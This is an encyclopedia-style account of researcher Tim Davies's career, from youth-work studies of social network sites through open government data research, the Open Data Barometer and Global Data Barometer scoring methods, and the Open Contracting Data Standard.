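# Tim Davies: his career from youth participation and open-data research to Connected by Data

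## From youth work to research on government data, 2003 to 2012

Tim Davies is a British researcher and facilitator who has worked on public participation, government data and the governance of technology for about twenty years. He worked part-time for the National Youth Agency, an English youth-work body, from 2003 to 2006, and founded the consultancy Practical Participation in 2005. From 2013 to 2015 he led a research network on open data in developing countries for the World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit Tim Berners-Lee set up in 2009. He also led development of the Open Data Barometer, an index of countries. He co-founded Open Data Services Co-operative, a worker-owned technical firm, and was a director there from 2015 to 2018. He co-edited the book *The State of Open Data* (2019) and was founding director of a second index, the Global Data Barometer. According to his staff biography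 (*Tim Davies*, Connected by Data), he is now Research and Practice Director at Connected by Data, the UK campaign Jeni Tennison founded to give communities a say in the governance of data and AI. His recent work there includes consulting students on AI in education.

Much of Davies's career concerns open data, which anyone may obtain, reuse and share for any purpose, in a form that computers can process. Open government data is open data published by public bodies, such as budgets, maps, company registers and election results. A scanned copy of a council's accounts falls short of this definition because software cannot easily add up the columns. Files that a mapping agency sells under a restrictive licence are not open either, even if computers can process them. The definition allows commercial use, which critics would later challenge.

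### Youth work and social network sites

Davies started out in youth participation, which means involving young people in decisions that affect them. The details come from *Interview with Tim Davies* (2010), a post on the government's data blog. He was a trainer and consultant for the National Youth Agency, set up Practical Participation to support youth participation through technology, and took a BA in Politics, Philosophy and Economics at Oxford in 2006. He briefly combined his work for the agency and the company with a job as marketing manager of a Fairtrade shop, then worked for the company full-time.

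His main research project in those years was a study with Pete Cranston for the agency. In *Youth Work and Social Networking*, Davies and Cranston (2008) asked how youth workers could best help young people handle the risks and make the most of the opportunities of sites such as Bebo, MySpace and Facebook. Over 60% of 13- to 17-year-olds already had a profile on such a site.

The study ran from December 2007 to August 2008. After a literature review, Davies and Cranston surveyed over 120 youth workers, managers and administrators online. They then held focus groups in Rotherham, Oxfordshire and Wiltshire with 27 people in all, aged 15 to 52. Participants heard scenarios, placed themselves along a line from risky to safe, and worked out in small groups what a youth worker should do. In the second phase, the researchers helped three youth services run short pilots. Rotherham developed staff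 training, Oxford tried out the sites in a youth centre and used them to promote its services, and Devon explored them as a way for young people to take part in decisions.

Most services blocked social network sites. Only 29% of survey respondents could reach them where they worked with young people, and over 45% of office settings blocked them. Yet most of the youth workers did not believe that blocking was effective, and they put far more trust in an adult supervising the session. Davies and Cranston added that blanket blocking could hide problems that workers need to know about, such as a teenager's plan to go to London to meet a "friend" from Bebo who may be a stranger. Many risks also begin outside the technology, in isolation, low self-esteem or peer pressure, which a filter does not address. *Online social networking report calls for positive policy approach*, in the trade magazine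 Children & Young People Now, summed up the recommendation as building capacity first rather than blocking first.

To build that capacity, Davies and Cranston proposed a checklist of four steps:

- **Survey:** find out what access staff have, who already uses the sites and what policies exist.
- **Safety:** give young people realistic guidance and give staff rules. The draft rules, which drew on the views of over 60 young people at a Devon festival, kept work profiles separate from personal ones and told staff not to accept young people's friend requests on the latter.
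- **Skills:** give every worker a basic understanding, make some confident users and train a few specialists.
- **Strategy:** decide where the sites can serve youth work itself, from advertising a club to online outreach.

Trainers had tried different approaches to the skills step. In one session, staff studied a paper model of a social network site. In another, they signed up to Bebo and added each other as friends, which the trainers judged far more effective at building confidence and understanding.

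Davies and Cranston admitted a likely selection bias, since an online survey with "social networking" in its title would attract people who already took an interest. Their workshops and focus groups suggest how large the bias was: 64% of survey respondents had used a social network site, compared with between one in ten and half of the people in the groups. It therefore means rather little that 90% of respondents saw a crucial role for youth work in helping young people with online risks, particularly as they were judging their own profession. A larger limitation is that the study recorded what workers believed and did, but did not measure whether young people came to less harm. Davies and Cranston called for research to test whether safety messages change behaviour more when youth workers deliver them in groups than when teachers deliver them in class.

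In a postscript they argued that whether a technology's effects are good or bad depends far more on how people adopt and use it than on its design. Davies soon took much the same approach to government data.

### Data.gov.uk and the Oxford dissertation

In 2009 Davies returned to Oxford for an MSc in Social Science of the Internet at the Oxford Internet Institute. He explained in the institute's *Alumni Story* (2019) that his work had come to rely on academic research, and he needed more social science and statistics to understand the papers. He meant to write his dissertation on young people and social network sites.

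Meanwhile, a long dispute over public data was intensifying. Jo Bates recounts in *This is what modern deregulation looks like* that public bodies had sought income from their data since the 1980s, as direct public funding shrank, and that the mapping agency Ordnance Survey had to fund itself from 1999. The Freedom of Information Act came fully into force in January 2005 and rules on reusing public information followed that July, but public bodies could still charge for reuse. *The Guardian* began its "Free Our Data" campaign in March 2006, according to the timeline in *Being open about data* (2017), which draws on Davies's later report. In 2008, Cambridge economists concluded in a study for the government that public bodies should supply unrefined digital data at the cost of making one more copy, which is generally zero.

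Prospect's *Mash the state* (2010) traces the political decision to a lunch in spring 2009 at Chequers, the prime minister's country house. Gordon Brown asked Berners-Lee how Britain could make the best use of the internet, Berners-Lee told him to put all the government's data on the web, and Brown agreed. In June Brown announced Berners-Lee's appointment as an adviser. A test version of the portal, data.gov.uk, appeared in September 2009 and the full site in January 2010. The Open Society Foundations' *Open data study* (2011) credits a combination of civic hackers (volunteer programmers who build tools from public data), sympathetic officials and a mandate from the top. That explanation fits the years of campaigning better, though the lunch may well explain the timing. Both Labour and the Conservatives promised open data in their 2010 manifestos, and the Conservative-Liberal coalition that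 replaced Brown's government in May published all departmental spending over £25,000.

Davies was invited to the bloggers' briefing on the test version, which fell on the day his draft research proposal was due. He rewrote the proposal around government data on the train there, and submitted it by email minutes before the deadline. He attributed the change of topic partly to luck, but he had also noticed a gap in the research. Other researchers had studied the economic potential of government data and the process of getting it online, and he wanted to know how people used it, especially in democratic engagement and public services.

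For his dissertation, *The potential of open government data as a tool in democratic engagement*, Davies (2010) interviewed people who had used datasets, ran an online survey, took part in open-data events and collected examples of how people used education data on a public wiki. In a December 2010 mailing-list message, *UK Government transparency update (and democracy?)*, he said his analysis drew on more than 40 cases. He recruited volunteers for the survey partly through the government's data blog, offering a draw for shopping vouchers. A week before the survey closed, he was asking for more responses, especially from people who did not think of themselves as "data-geeks". Because the respondents were volunteers, the cases can show the range of uses but not how common each one was.

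Early in the analysis, he described three clusters of users. Some people wanted to understand government and make it more efficient and accountable. Others cared about innovation and were building tools and platforms, particularly for the semantic web, a version of the web in which software can link and interpret data. The rest needed data for a specific issue. The clusters overlapped, since someone who used data for a cause often wanted it for commercial work as well.

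In September 2010 he published *Open data, democracy and public sector reform* (Davies 2010), a report based on the dissertation. He argued that data is not just for developers. Policy-makers and programmers tended to think of large visualisations and apps, but a resident could find a single fact in a spreadsheet and campaign on it locally. Earlier that summer he had suggested, as a hunch, that people working in Excel might create the most change. He also argued that open data changes who the gatekeepers are. Newspapers, companies and citizens could now offer their own readings of official data, although the government kept considerable power because it chose the categories in which to record it.

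His results on public services were less encouraging. Open data helped mainly by improving markets, because it gave entrepreneurs information that certain firms had previously kept to themselves. He found no case where it had helped local communities debate and reshape a service. This was an awkward result for someone with a background in participation. It was also an early one, since data.gov.uk had been fully open for only a few months when he did the fieldwork.

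In the December message, Davies distinguished at least three routes from open data to democratic change. People can use data to hold representatives to account, through campaigns, the media or the ballot box. They can use it to work with officials on policy, or with public bodies and firms on better services. They can also use it individually to choose between services, and so depend less on collective decisions. He thought entrepreneurial projects had more in common with the last two routes, and that people who see democracy as collective problem-solving might regard individual choice as corrosive. He wanted open-data advocates to ask who gains and who loses power when a government releases data.

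### Doctoral research at Southampton

Davies pursued these questions at the University of Southampton. His Internet Governance Forum biography from about 2011, *Davies Timothy (Mr), University of Southampton, UK*, gives his PhD topic as the impacts of open government data on democratic engagement. His profile at Digitally Connected, a network on young people and digital media, also refers to his doctoral work and places him in Southampton's Web Science Doctoral Training Centre. His profile at The Conversation mentions the doctoral work too.

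The computer-science bibliography dblp lists a 2011 conference paper that Davies wrote with George Kuk and a 2013 one he wrote with Mark Frank. In the 2013 paper, whose title begins "There's no such thing as raw data", they examined the "socio-technical life" of a government dataset, meaning the people and systems that shape it. Davies also co-wrote *Open data and charities*, a review for the Nominet Trust, with Hall, Shadbolt and colleagues. Its foreword described charities' use of open data as still in its infancy.

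He does not appear to have completed the doctorate. A 2016 article on open-data research by Davies and Perini still gave Southampton as his affiliation, but the list of Web Science doctoral students on the University of Southampton's *Our students* page does not include him. His current biographies, at Connected by Data and in Tech Policy Press' *Tim Davies*, mention only his two Oxford degrees. The university page may be incomplete, but few researchers would leave a doctorate out of both biographies.

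### The 2012 special issue

With Zainab Bawa, Davies edited a special issue of the *Journal of Community Informatics* on open government data. They released it in stages between April and December 2012 because policy was moving faster than scholarly publishing usually does. The editors argued that people's differing capacity to obtain and use data helps determine who benefits from it, whereas early advocates had implied that releasing data would be enough to improve policy and make governments more accountable. In practice, open data did not work through "armchair auditors", ordinary citizens who were supposed to comb through the data and influence decisions directly.

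Several of the contributors worked in Indian cities. Bhuvaneswari Raman studied land-ownership records in Bangalore and asked which groups could use them in practice. Nithya V. Raman tried to obtain data on bus routes and public toilets in Chennai, and her account shows that the best information may exist only in an official's memory or in informal notes, which data portals don't capture. Sharadini Rath turned government datasets into maps, but understood what they meant only after discussing them with local elected representatives, who did not necessarily act on them. These single cases cannot establish how often open data fails, but they show that data can be published successfully and still not be interpreted or lead to a political response.

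Bates's article was the most political in the collection. She took her title from Francis Maude, the minister in charge of the coalition's transparency policy, who told a London conference in November 2010 that open data was "what modern deregulation looks like". Bates argued that the government presented the release of data as transparency while also using it to bring markets into public services. A 2011 policy paper proposed opening every public service except national security and the judiciary to outside competitors, who would use open data to learn what services cost and how well they performed. Bates also doubted some supporters' claim that free data would pay for itself through tax, since the companies that profited might pay their taxes elsewhere.

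The minister's words and the government's own proposals support Bates's reading of the government's intentions. Her evidence is weaker for the claim that many open-data advocates had not noticed the marketisation agenda. She relied there on event observation and 21 anonymous interviews, none of them with the politicians she had tried to reach. In 2011 it was also too early to show that published data had moved services into private hands. Bates did not want governments to keep their data closed. She conceded that large companies could probably still buy access at prices that independent developers and citizens could not afford, so closure might strengthen the monopolies she feared.

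Davies and Bawa featured her charge prominently in their introduction and did not try to rebut it. They presented it as a question about whether the movement risked being co-opted, alongside a tension they acknowledged themselves between open data for citizens and open data for markets. They also said that raising such questions did not mean arguing for or against openness. Davies had already made a milder version of her charge in 2010, when he separated consumer choice from collective decision-making. He and Bawa took up her call for communities to imagine other futures for open data, and made it one of five themes for further research. They planned to pursue that research from 2013 in a project on developing countries with the World Wide Web Foundation and Canada's International Development Research Centre.

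## How the Open Data Barometer scored countries, 2013 to 2015

At the Web Foundation, Davies studied the effects of open data by coordinating a network of researchers, who each examined one case closely, and by helping to build the Open Data Barometer, which scored whole countries.

### The developing-countries research network

The network's project, "Exploring the Emerging Impacts of Open Data in Developing Countries", grew out of a workshop in Brasilia in April 2012. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) funded it and the Web Foundation ran it. Davies and Perini (2016) recalled in *Researching the emerging impacts of open data* that almost no published evidence existed in 2012 on whether open-data initiatives delivered what they promised, and that outsiders had done most of the early research in developing countries. The organisers therefore asked for proposals from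 teams led by researchers in those countries. They received over 90, chose 17 and paired each team with a mentor.

Each team started from a public decision or problem, such as a national budget or a city service, then looked for the data people used. Earlier research had usually started from a government portal, but in developing countries NGOs, international agencies and companies often hold the relevant data. The cases included Nigeria's online budget, court data in Argentina, Chile and Paraguay, and the effects of Kenya's portal on people in slums and rural settlements.

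The first findings, from 13 countries, appeared in July 2014 in the Web Foundation's *Open Data in Developing Countries*. They describe two ways open data can lead to change. In a "domino effect", the data must first be good, then journalists or NGOs must be able to interpret it, and then officials must be willing to respond. Many of these conditions were weak or absent in the countries studied. In a "ripple effect", change is indirect, as when a government that considers publishing its data may start to collect it better, or officials and campaigners may begin to work together.

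The ripple effect is plausible but hard to test, because even a failed attempt to get data can count as a success if it makes people want better data. Davies and Perini relabelled the "emerging impacts" in their framework as "emerging outcomes" because case studies cannot firmly prove impact.

Other findings were that governments often held back sensitive datasets and that their statistical agencies lacked the capacity to collect some economically valuable ones. Some of the greatest effects were local, although most open-data policy was national. Many organisations that might have used open data already got what they needed through personal contacts. In Uganda, community radio and trusted local people were important for reaching those without internet access. In Nepal, people worried that neighbouring countries with larger technology industries would make the money from Nepali data.

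Montano and Silva's follow-up evaluation, *Exploring the Emerging Impacts of Open Data in Developing Countries (OODC)*, found signs that the studies had begun to influence how people around the world understood open data, a more modest result than better governance.

### From survey answers to a country score

The Barometer is a composite index, which combines many measurements into a single score for each country using chosen weights. The Web Foundation produced the first edition with the Open Data Institute, a non-profit that Berners-Lee and Nigel Shadbolt founded. Davies wrote the report, *Open Data Barometer* (2013), and designed the method with Hania Farhan and Jose Alonso. Jeni Tennison, who later founded Connected by Data, also contributed. Davies was also lead author of the second edition, with Raed Sharif and Alonso, according to its *Acknowledgements*. The second edition's *Method*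 sets out the calculation in full.

The first part of each country's score came from an expert survey. A researcher for each country answered questions on a scale from 0 to 10, such as how well resourced the government's open-data initiative was. They followed scoring guidance and cited evidence for every score. A reviewer then checked the answers, and the central team checked them again.

The second part of the score was a check of actual datasets. A small team of technical specialists looked for 15 kinds of data in each country, including the budget, the company register, transport timetables and election results, and answered ten questions about each kind. In 2013 the country experts had looked for the data themselves, covering 14 kinds, but the work turned out to need different skills.

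| Question | Points for "yes" |
|---|---|
| Does the data exist? | 5 |
| Is it online from the government in any form? | 10 |
| Is it machine-readable (in a format software can process)? | 15 |
| Can users download it in bulk? | 15 |
| Is it free of charge? | 15 |
| Does it have an open licence? | 15 |
| Is it up to date? | 10 |
| Is its publication sustainable? | 5 |
| Is it easy to find information about it? | 5 |
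| Do its key elements have linked-data identifiers (web addresses that connect them to other data)? | 5 |

Data that was not machine-readable earned no points on the last seven questions, and outdated data in any format lost 5 points. If a ministry published its current budget as a PDF, for example, the budget would score 15 out of 100, with 5 points for existing and 10 for being online.

Suppose the ministry instead publishes a current spreadsheet that is free, available in bulk, easy to find and sustainably published, but has no open licence or linked-data identifiers. It loses 15 points for the licence and 5 for the identifiers, so it scores 80. It does not count as open data, because that requires a "yes" to all four 15-point questions. An outdated spreadsheet that meets those four conditions but fails every later question does count as open, although it scores only 70. The average score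 and the share of open datasets therefore measure different things.

The third source was secondary data, which other organisations had already collected. The team used five indicators: the World Bank's figures on internet use, Freedom House's ratings of political freedom, a United Nations index of online public services, and two World Economic Forum measures of how governments and firms approach technology.

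All these numbers came on different scales, so the team converted them to z-scores. A z-score restates a measurement as its distance from the average, counted in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the values are spread):

z = (score − average) ÷ standard deviation

If the average answer to a question were 4 and the standard deviation 2, a country that scored 7 would have a z-score of 1.5. In the second edition, the team kept the averages and standard deviations from 2013. Recalculating them would have reset the average z-score to zero and hidden any general improvement.

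The team then grouped the measurements into three sub-indexes:

- **Readiness** covered how well placed government, business and citizens were to benefit from open data. It combined survey answers with the secondary data.
- **Implementation** came from the dataset checks, in three groups: data for accountability, for innovation and for social policy. The team left the individual dataset scores on their 0–100 scale so that readers could compare them, and converted only the combined result to a z-score.
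- **Impact** came from six survey questions, two each on political, social and economic effects.

In the second edition, implementation made up half of the overall score, and readiness and impact a quarter each. Finally, the team rescaled the results so that the highest country got 100 and the lowest got 0:

scaled score = 100 × (x − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

A country that scored 100 had the best result in the sample, not necessarily perfect open data, and a country that scored 0 could still have some open data.

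### The results

The first edition covered 77 countries. Over 55% had some kind of open-data initiative, but far fewer published much open data. Davies reported in the chapter *Open Government Data* that only 71 of 1,078 datasets (6.6%) were fully open. Excluding the 257 cases where the national government did not hold the data, the share was still below one in ten. Many datasets had restrictive or unclear licences, and many were not available in bulk.

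Census and trade data scored best, because statistical agencies were used to publishing regularly. Land and company registers were the least likely to be open. Davies named charging for data as one barrier, since some agencies depended on the income, as Ordnance Survey had. He also asked whether open-data initiatives could deliver information that might threaten powerful interests.

The UK came first with 100 and the United States second with 93. This selection from the Barometer's 2013 ranking shows how the scaled scores work:

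| Rank | Country | Overall score | Readiness | Implementation | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UK | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 | US | 93 | 95 | 87 | 100 |
| 25 | Mexico | 40 | 49 | 45 | 8 |
| 50 | Tunisia | 21 | 64 | 11 | 26 |
| 77 | Mali | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The UK scored 100 overall but did not have the highest impact, and Mali scored 0 despite having some readiness. Davies called social impact the UK's weakest area and noted that the government was increasingly asking for an economic case before releasing data.

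The second edition, published in January 2015, covered 86 countries and 1,290 datasets. Davies and colleagues reported in *Key findings* that just over 10% of the datasets were fully open, up from 7% in the previous edition, though a different group had checked the datasets, and the team later judged that it had scored Denmark and Iceland too generously in 2013. The data that matters most for accountability remained scarce. Only 8% of countries published open data on government spending, 6% on government contracts and 3% on company ownership.

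The Open Data Barometer also sorted countries into four groups. The "high capacity" group had established policies and people able to use the data, while "emerging and advancing" countries were still trying to spread open data practices across government. "Capacity constrained" countries lacked skills, internet access or reliable records. In the six "one-sided" countries, including Saudi Arabia and Qatar, governments published selected data but gave citizens little freedom to act on it.

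Kenya, which had launched a high-profile portal in 2011, had the largest fall within the capacity-constrained group. *Global rankings* records that it fell 27 places and that its score dropped from 43 to 26. The government had rarely updated the portal and had not put a policy framework into force. In an earlier survey by the network's Kenyan partner, the Jesuit Hakimani Trust, at most 14% of citizens had heard of the portal or used it.

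The UK stayed in first place. Alonso (2015) attributed this mainly to implementation, on which the UK scored 94, ten points ahead of the United States. The UK was the only G7 country with an open company register. But he stressed that its policies were far from perfect, since it often published its spending data late and had sold off the national file of postal addresses in the same year that France's postal service opened its postcodes.

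The Open Data Institute, which helped fund the first edition, had secured £10 million from a UK government agency. Readers had reason to know about this connection because the ranking put the UK first, though nothing suggests that the money influenced the scores. The UK came first again when IDRC funded the second edition, and the team published its data so that others could check the results.

### Problems with the method

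The first report contained an error about its own weights. It stated that the three sub-indexes counted equally, when in fact implementation counted for 60% and the other two for 20% each. The authors corrected this in the second edition and reduced implementation to 50%. The mistake was in the description rather than the calculation, so it did not change the ranking, but it would have misled anyone trying to understand it. Mexico and Tunisia are a good example. A simple average of their three published sub-scores is about 34 for both, yet Mexico ranked 25 places higher because it had published much more data. (The comparison is rough, since the team rescaled each sub-index separately.)

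The measure of impact had a more serious problem, which was a lack of evidence. Researchers looked for media stories and academic papers that credited open data with some change, and gave higher scores for more and stronger examples. They found few in 2013, when the median score was 0 on five of the six questions and 1 on the sixth, accountability. Because most scores were zero, a few stories could change a country's position a lot. Uganda finished slightly above the Netherlands on impact, although its implementation score was 13 and the Dutch score was 67.

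Davies and his colleagues acknowledged in *Method* that this was only a rough proxy. Researchers could miss effects that nobody had written about, and journalists could wrongly credit open data or report hoped-for benefits as real ones. Partly for this reason, Davies and his colleagues gave impact a low weight.

They were less cautious in their main findings, where they wrote that initiatives with senior backing and sustained resources were "much more likely to achieve impact". They also noted that the UK, the United States and Sweden had collected stories of businesses using open data, which helped those countries' economic impact scores. The correlation may therefore partly reflect better publicity, since well-funded initiatives can afford to publicise their successes.

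Other researchers questioned whether a global ranking was the right tool. In *Measurement*, a chapter in a book Davies co-edited, Lämmerhirt and Brandusescu (2019) reviewed the main open-data indexes. Lämmerhirt had led research for the Global Open Data Index, a competitor to the Barometer. The chapter reported criticism that a common standard favours governments in richer countries, which have more means to improve, and can discourage low-ranked ones. Supporters of rankings replied that a low score can push a government to act. Lämmerhirt and Brandusescu found little evidence on how governments respond, though case studies in the UK, Argentina and Ukraine suggested that civil servants used the indexes to check their progress and plan improvements. The chapter also warned that targets can encourage the wrong behaviour, such as weaker commitments in other areas of transparency.

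The second edition shows how the design could disadvantage poorer countries. Civil-society groups in Nepal and Uganda had built their own data portals, but the Barometer mainly measured government activity. The report acknowledged that the scores did not fully capture this work, and both countries' scores fell slightly. The focus on government is hard to reconcile with the research network's finding that much of the useful data in such countries comes from outside government.

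A related criticism is that indexes measure the supply of data better than its use. In *Comparing open data benchmarks*, Zuiderwijk, Pirannejad and Susha compared nine indexes to help policymakers avoid misreading the rankings. Most of the nine did not measure whether people took part in using the data. Carlos Iglesias, who helped to coordinate the Barometer's second edition and later became its lead researcher, answered a similar objection in GIJN's *FOIA This! The Depressing State of Open Data*. He agreed that demand was very important and pointed to indicators on training and on governments' engagement with civil society, but said that with limited resources the team had concentrated on what officials control.

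Davies had anticipated some of these objections in 2013, when he called the index "necessarily a subjective construction" and its rankings a starting point for exploration rather than a definitive judgement. He also published the data so that others could choose different weights. This was a fair defence of the research but a weaker answer to the complaint about rankings, since a minister who sees a country in 50th place is unlikely to recalculate the index. The dataset checks were the strongest part of the Barometer because anyone could follow the links and verify the answers, while the overall ranks depended much more on the authors' choices.

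### Later editions and the end of the Web Foundation

Others continued the Barometer after Davies left. The fourth edition, the Web Foundation's *Open Data Barometer* (2017), covered 115 countries and found that only 7% of datasets were fully open. That share was lower than in the second edition, but the sample had grown by 29 countries, so the drop does not show that governments had closed data they once published. On whether open data had helped include marginalised groups, 71% of countries scored zero and none scored above 4 out of 10.

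The Web Foundation closed at the end of September 2024. In their farewell letter (Web Foundation, 2024), Berners-Lee and his co-founder Rosemary Leith explained that nearly 70% of the world's population was now online, up from just over 20% in 2009, and that many other organisations were defending the web. Berners-Lee wanted to concentrate on Solid, a technology meant to give people control over their own data. The letter still linked to the Barometer's website, and the team had also deposited the 2013 data in Zenodo, a permanent research archive hosted by CERN.

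## Data standards, The State of Open Data and the Global Data Barometer, 2014 to 2022

The Open Data Barometer's second edition showed that few governments published open data on contracts and company ownership. Two months later, Davies helped found a firm that worked on the technical side of publishing both.

### Open Data Services Co-operative

Open Data Services Co-operative dates from 24 March 2015, according to Companies House's *OPEN DATA SERVICES CO-OPERATIVE LIMITED*. According to Mills (2018), in *Making a difference … Freelancers find a new way of working*, four freelancers set it up as equal owners, with an equal say and share of the profits. They already had some work and did not want to decide who would be the boss. By 2018 the firm had 15 people around the UK and no office, and its annual turnover had grown from £250,000 to over £800,000. Davies was a director until 2018.

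Most of the work concerned data standards, which are agreed sets of fields and identifiers that let people combine data from different publishers. Without a standard, one charitable foundation might label a column "Amount" while another labels it "Award (£000s)", and somebody has to reconcile the two before adding them up.

The 360Giving standard deals with this problem for grants. According to a company profile on Koala, the co-operative ran the standard's UK help desk and built GrantNav, a site for searching the data. 360Giving's *As Recipient* lists a £30,000 grant to the co-operative itself from the Barrow Cadbury Trust in December 2017. For OpenOwnership, the co-operative worked on a standard for recording who really owns a company, because hidden ownership makes it easier to evade tax and launder money. It also supported the Open Contracting Data Standard (OCDS), which covers public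 contracts.

It is hard to tell how much of this work Davies did himself. His Connected by Data biography lists developing data standards among his work, but credits the team with the technical support for all three initiatives.

### One contract from planning to completion

The OCDS covers everything a public body does to award a contract and carry it out. Each contracting process has a single identifier, the OCID, made up of the publisher's registered prefix and a code for the process, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *How does the OCDS work?*. When something changes, the publisher issues a new file, called a release, and leaves earlier releases unchanged. A record lists all the releases for a process and can also include a compiled version with the latest value of every field, according to the Open Contracting Partnership's *How is OCDS data published?*.

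For example, the London Borough of Barnet wanted a company to provide care and support at Wood Court, a housing scheme of 39 flats. The Cabinet Office (2026) published each notice about the contract under the same identifier, ocds-h6vhtk-05543c.

| Date | Stage | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2025 | Planning | Estimated value of £2.975 million; invitation to a meeting for possible suppliers |
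| 3 October 2025 | Tender | Estimated value of £4.5 million; bids judged 60% on technical quality, 30% on price and 10% on social value |
| 6 January 2026 | Award | Six bids, four of them from small or medium-sized firms; Evergreen Homecare Services wins; value of £4.5 million |

The contract was due to start in April 2026, so the January record ends with the award. The standard lets publishers add later payments, progress updates, extensions, changes to the terms, and completion or early termination under the same OCID.

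Because the notices share an identifier, a resident can see that the estimate rose by half between planning and tender, but the notices include no reason for the rise. The higher figure may include an optional extension to March 2031, though the resident would have to ask the council to confirm this. The award value equals the estimate, so it may be the contract's maximum value rather than the winning price. The entry for a conflict-of-interest document contains only the words "Not published". The winner's entry does include its company number, which a researcher could use to connect the contract to data on the firm's owners.

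Someone who looked only at the compiled version would see £4.5 million and miss the earlier figure. Keeping every release prevents this, but it also helps make the standard hard to adopt. The Open Contracting Partnership's *'Easy' Releases* acknowledges that some publishers' systems do not store past data. Those publishers can issue a single release and replace it after each change, but outsiders who want a history then have to keep downloading copies.

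Correct formatting does not guarantee correct data either. In the same guide, a sample contract for cleaning a city hall in Paraguay has a signing date almost eleven months before the tender notice. The date is in the right format, so checking only the file's structure would not reveal the mistake.

Governments publish less about the completion of public contracts than about any other stage. *First Edition Report* (Davies and Fumega, 2022) gives results from 109 countries for the Global Data Barometer, the successor to the Open Data Barometer. About 80% of the countries published at least some information on tenders and awards, but only 30% published any on the delivery of what they had bought.

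Where governments use the standard, people can copy each other's tools. Moldova has a contracts dashboard modelled on one for ProZorro, Ukraine's procurement platform. In Ecuador, the non-profit Fundapi used OCDS data to track emergency purchasing during the pandemic. The evidence of savings is weaker. Mills wrote in a promotional article for Co-operatives UK that the standard had helped to save hundreds of thousands of dollars in Ukraine, where the co-operative had assisted ProZorro, but the article included no calculation.

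### The State of Open Data

After leaving the co-operative, Davies was listed in the programme of TICTeC, a civic-technology conference, as co-director of his consultancy, Practical Participation. He was there to present findings from *The State of Open Data: Histories and Horizons* (2019), which he edited with Stephen Walker, Mor Rubinstein and Fernando Perini. IDRC, the Canadian funder of his earlier research network, paid for the book and published it with African Minds.

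The State of Open Data reviews the open data movement's first decade. Davies, Walker and colleagues spent 18 months assembling its 37 short chapters, written by almost 70 authors with help from over 200 other contributors. The chapters examine open data from the perspectives of different sectors, regions and communities. Lämmerhirt and Brandusescu's chapter on measurement criticises global rankings.

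The editors acknowledged "gaps between promise and reality" and thought the movement needed to reconsider its direction. After thousands of projects to open data, it was starting to concentrate on specific problems and to work within other fields, including those already trying to solve them. Meanwhile, privacy and people's rights over data had become central to public debate. This differed considerably from the early hope that publishing data would be enough, which Davies had questioned since 2010.

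Beth Noveck, a professor at New York University, called The State of Open Data "an urgent testament" to open data's role in solving public problems, but she was writing an endorsement for the cover. Social Science Space's *Free Essay Collection Examines State of Open Data* (2020) described the collection without assessing its arguments. According to the project's website, the evidence came from the open-data community. That gave the authors inside knowledge, but it also makes the book closer to a self-assessment than to an independent evaluation.

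### The Global Data Barometer

In mid-2019, IDRC's Open Data for Development network and researchers at the Open Government Partnership, an alliance of governments and civil-society groups, began to discuss reviving the Open Data Barometer. The book's conclusions and interviews with past users convinced the organisers that they needed a broader index that also covered data shared under restrictions and the rules that protect personal data. At a workshop in early 2020, participants settled on the theme of "data for the public good".

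Connected by Data calls Davies the founding director of the Global Data Barometer, and other profiles have called him its research lead or a co-founder. The 2022 report credits him more precisely, as one of seven people who worked on early project development and as co-author with Silvana Fumega, who directed the project. His title of founding director is consistent with her role if he led the project first and she then took over. Nicolas Grossman and David Zamora designed and calculated the index, so Davies seems to have been less involved in the scoring than he was at the Open Data Barometer, whose method he had helped to design.

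Fieldwork began in May 2021 and covered 109 countries, with 113 researchers working through 12 regional hubs. They looked for evidence from the previous two years. The index has 39 main indicators from this survey and 14 from other organisations' data. The team had planned a larger survey, but the pandemic disrupted the work and early tests suggested that asking more questions would produce worse answers. The themes that remained were climate action, company information, health and COVID-19, land, political integrity, public finance and procurement.

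The indicators fall into four groups, which the report calls pillars:

| Pillar | What it measures | One result |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Rules that protect personal data and rules that require other data to be published | 98 countries had some data-protection framework, but in 13 of them it lacked the force of law |
| Capability | Internet access, skills, institutions and the political freedom to use data | 23 countries had widespread, regular data training for civil servants |
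| Availability | Whether datasets exist, are open and contain the fields people need | 10.63% of datasets were fully open |
| Use and impact | Whether people use data in four specific ways, and with what effect | 20 countries had no notable examples |

The researchers scored most survey indicators in three steps. They first checked a law or dataset for a list of desirable features worth up to 100 points, with half marks for a partial answer. The result was then multiplied by a figure for existence (whether it really exists, and in what form) and another for extent (how much of the country it covers):

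score = features × existence × extent

Suppose a land dataset has features worth 80 points and covers the whole country, but a university publishes it without government involvement. The existence multiplier is then 0.9 and the extent multiplier is 1, so the score is 80 × 0.9 × 1 = 72. If the dataset covered only one region, the extent multiplier would reduce the score further.

Unlike the Open Data Barometer, which rescaled its results so that the best country always scored 100, the Global Data Barometer gives 100 only to a country that meets every benchmark. No country scored above 70, and the average was 34.38. The benchmarks were achievable, since a hypothetical country with the best result on every indicator would score 95.92. Davies and Fumega described the index as a rating rather than a ranking, although they printed lists of the top five countries in each region.

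### What the wider index found

The share of fully open datasets was about the same as in the Open Data Barometer's second edition, and higher than the 7% in its fourth. The studies covered different datasets and countries, so the comparison is rough. A looser definition, which accepts small weaknesses such as a licence that is hard to find, raises the share to 17%. Only 11 of the 374 datasets checked in Africa met that definition. Some national initiatives had also weakened. The UK, which had come first in both rankings Davies worked on, had let its open-data activities decline since 2016.

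The results for individual datasets varied a lot. The "open" column here uses the looser definition:

| Dataset | Countries with some data online | Countries with open data |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | 100 | 37 |
| COVID-19 vaccination | 95 | 31 |
| Company register | 78 | 24 |
| Greenhouse-gas emissions | 73 | 28 |
| Land tenure (who holds rights over land) | 53 | 11 |
| Politicians' and officials' asset declarations | 50 | 4 |
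| Beneficial ownership (who really owns companies) | 33 | 10 |

The results for contracts and company ownership look much better than in 2015, when 6% of countries published open data on contracts and 3% on company ownership. Part of the improvement comes from the looser definition, and the procurement figure includes countries where only a city or a single agency publishes. Davies and Fumega attributed the relatively strong results on budgets and contracts to long campaigns and technical help for governments. That is plausible, but budget and contract systems were also more widely digitised to begin with.

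The governance indicators show that 103 countries had rules requiring asset declarations and 53 required structured data, but only four had open data on them. An index of openness alone would record those four, but not whether the other countries lacked a law or had failed to implement one. In most countries, then, campaigners do not need to start by asking for a new disclosure law.

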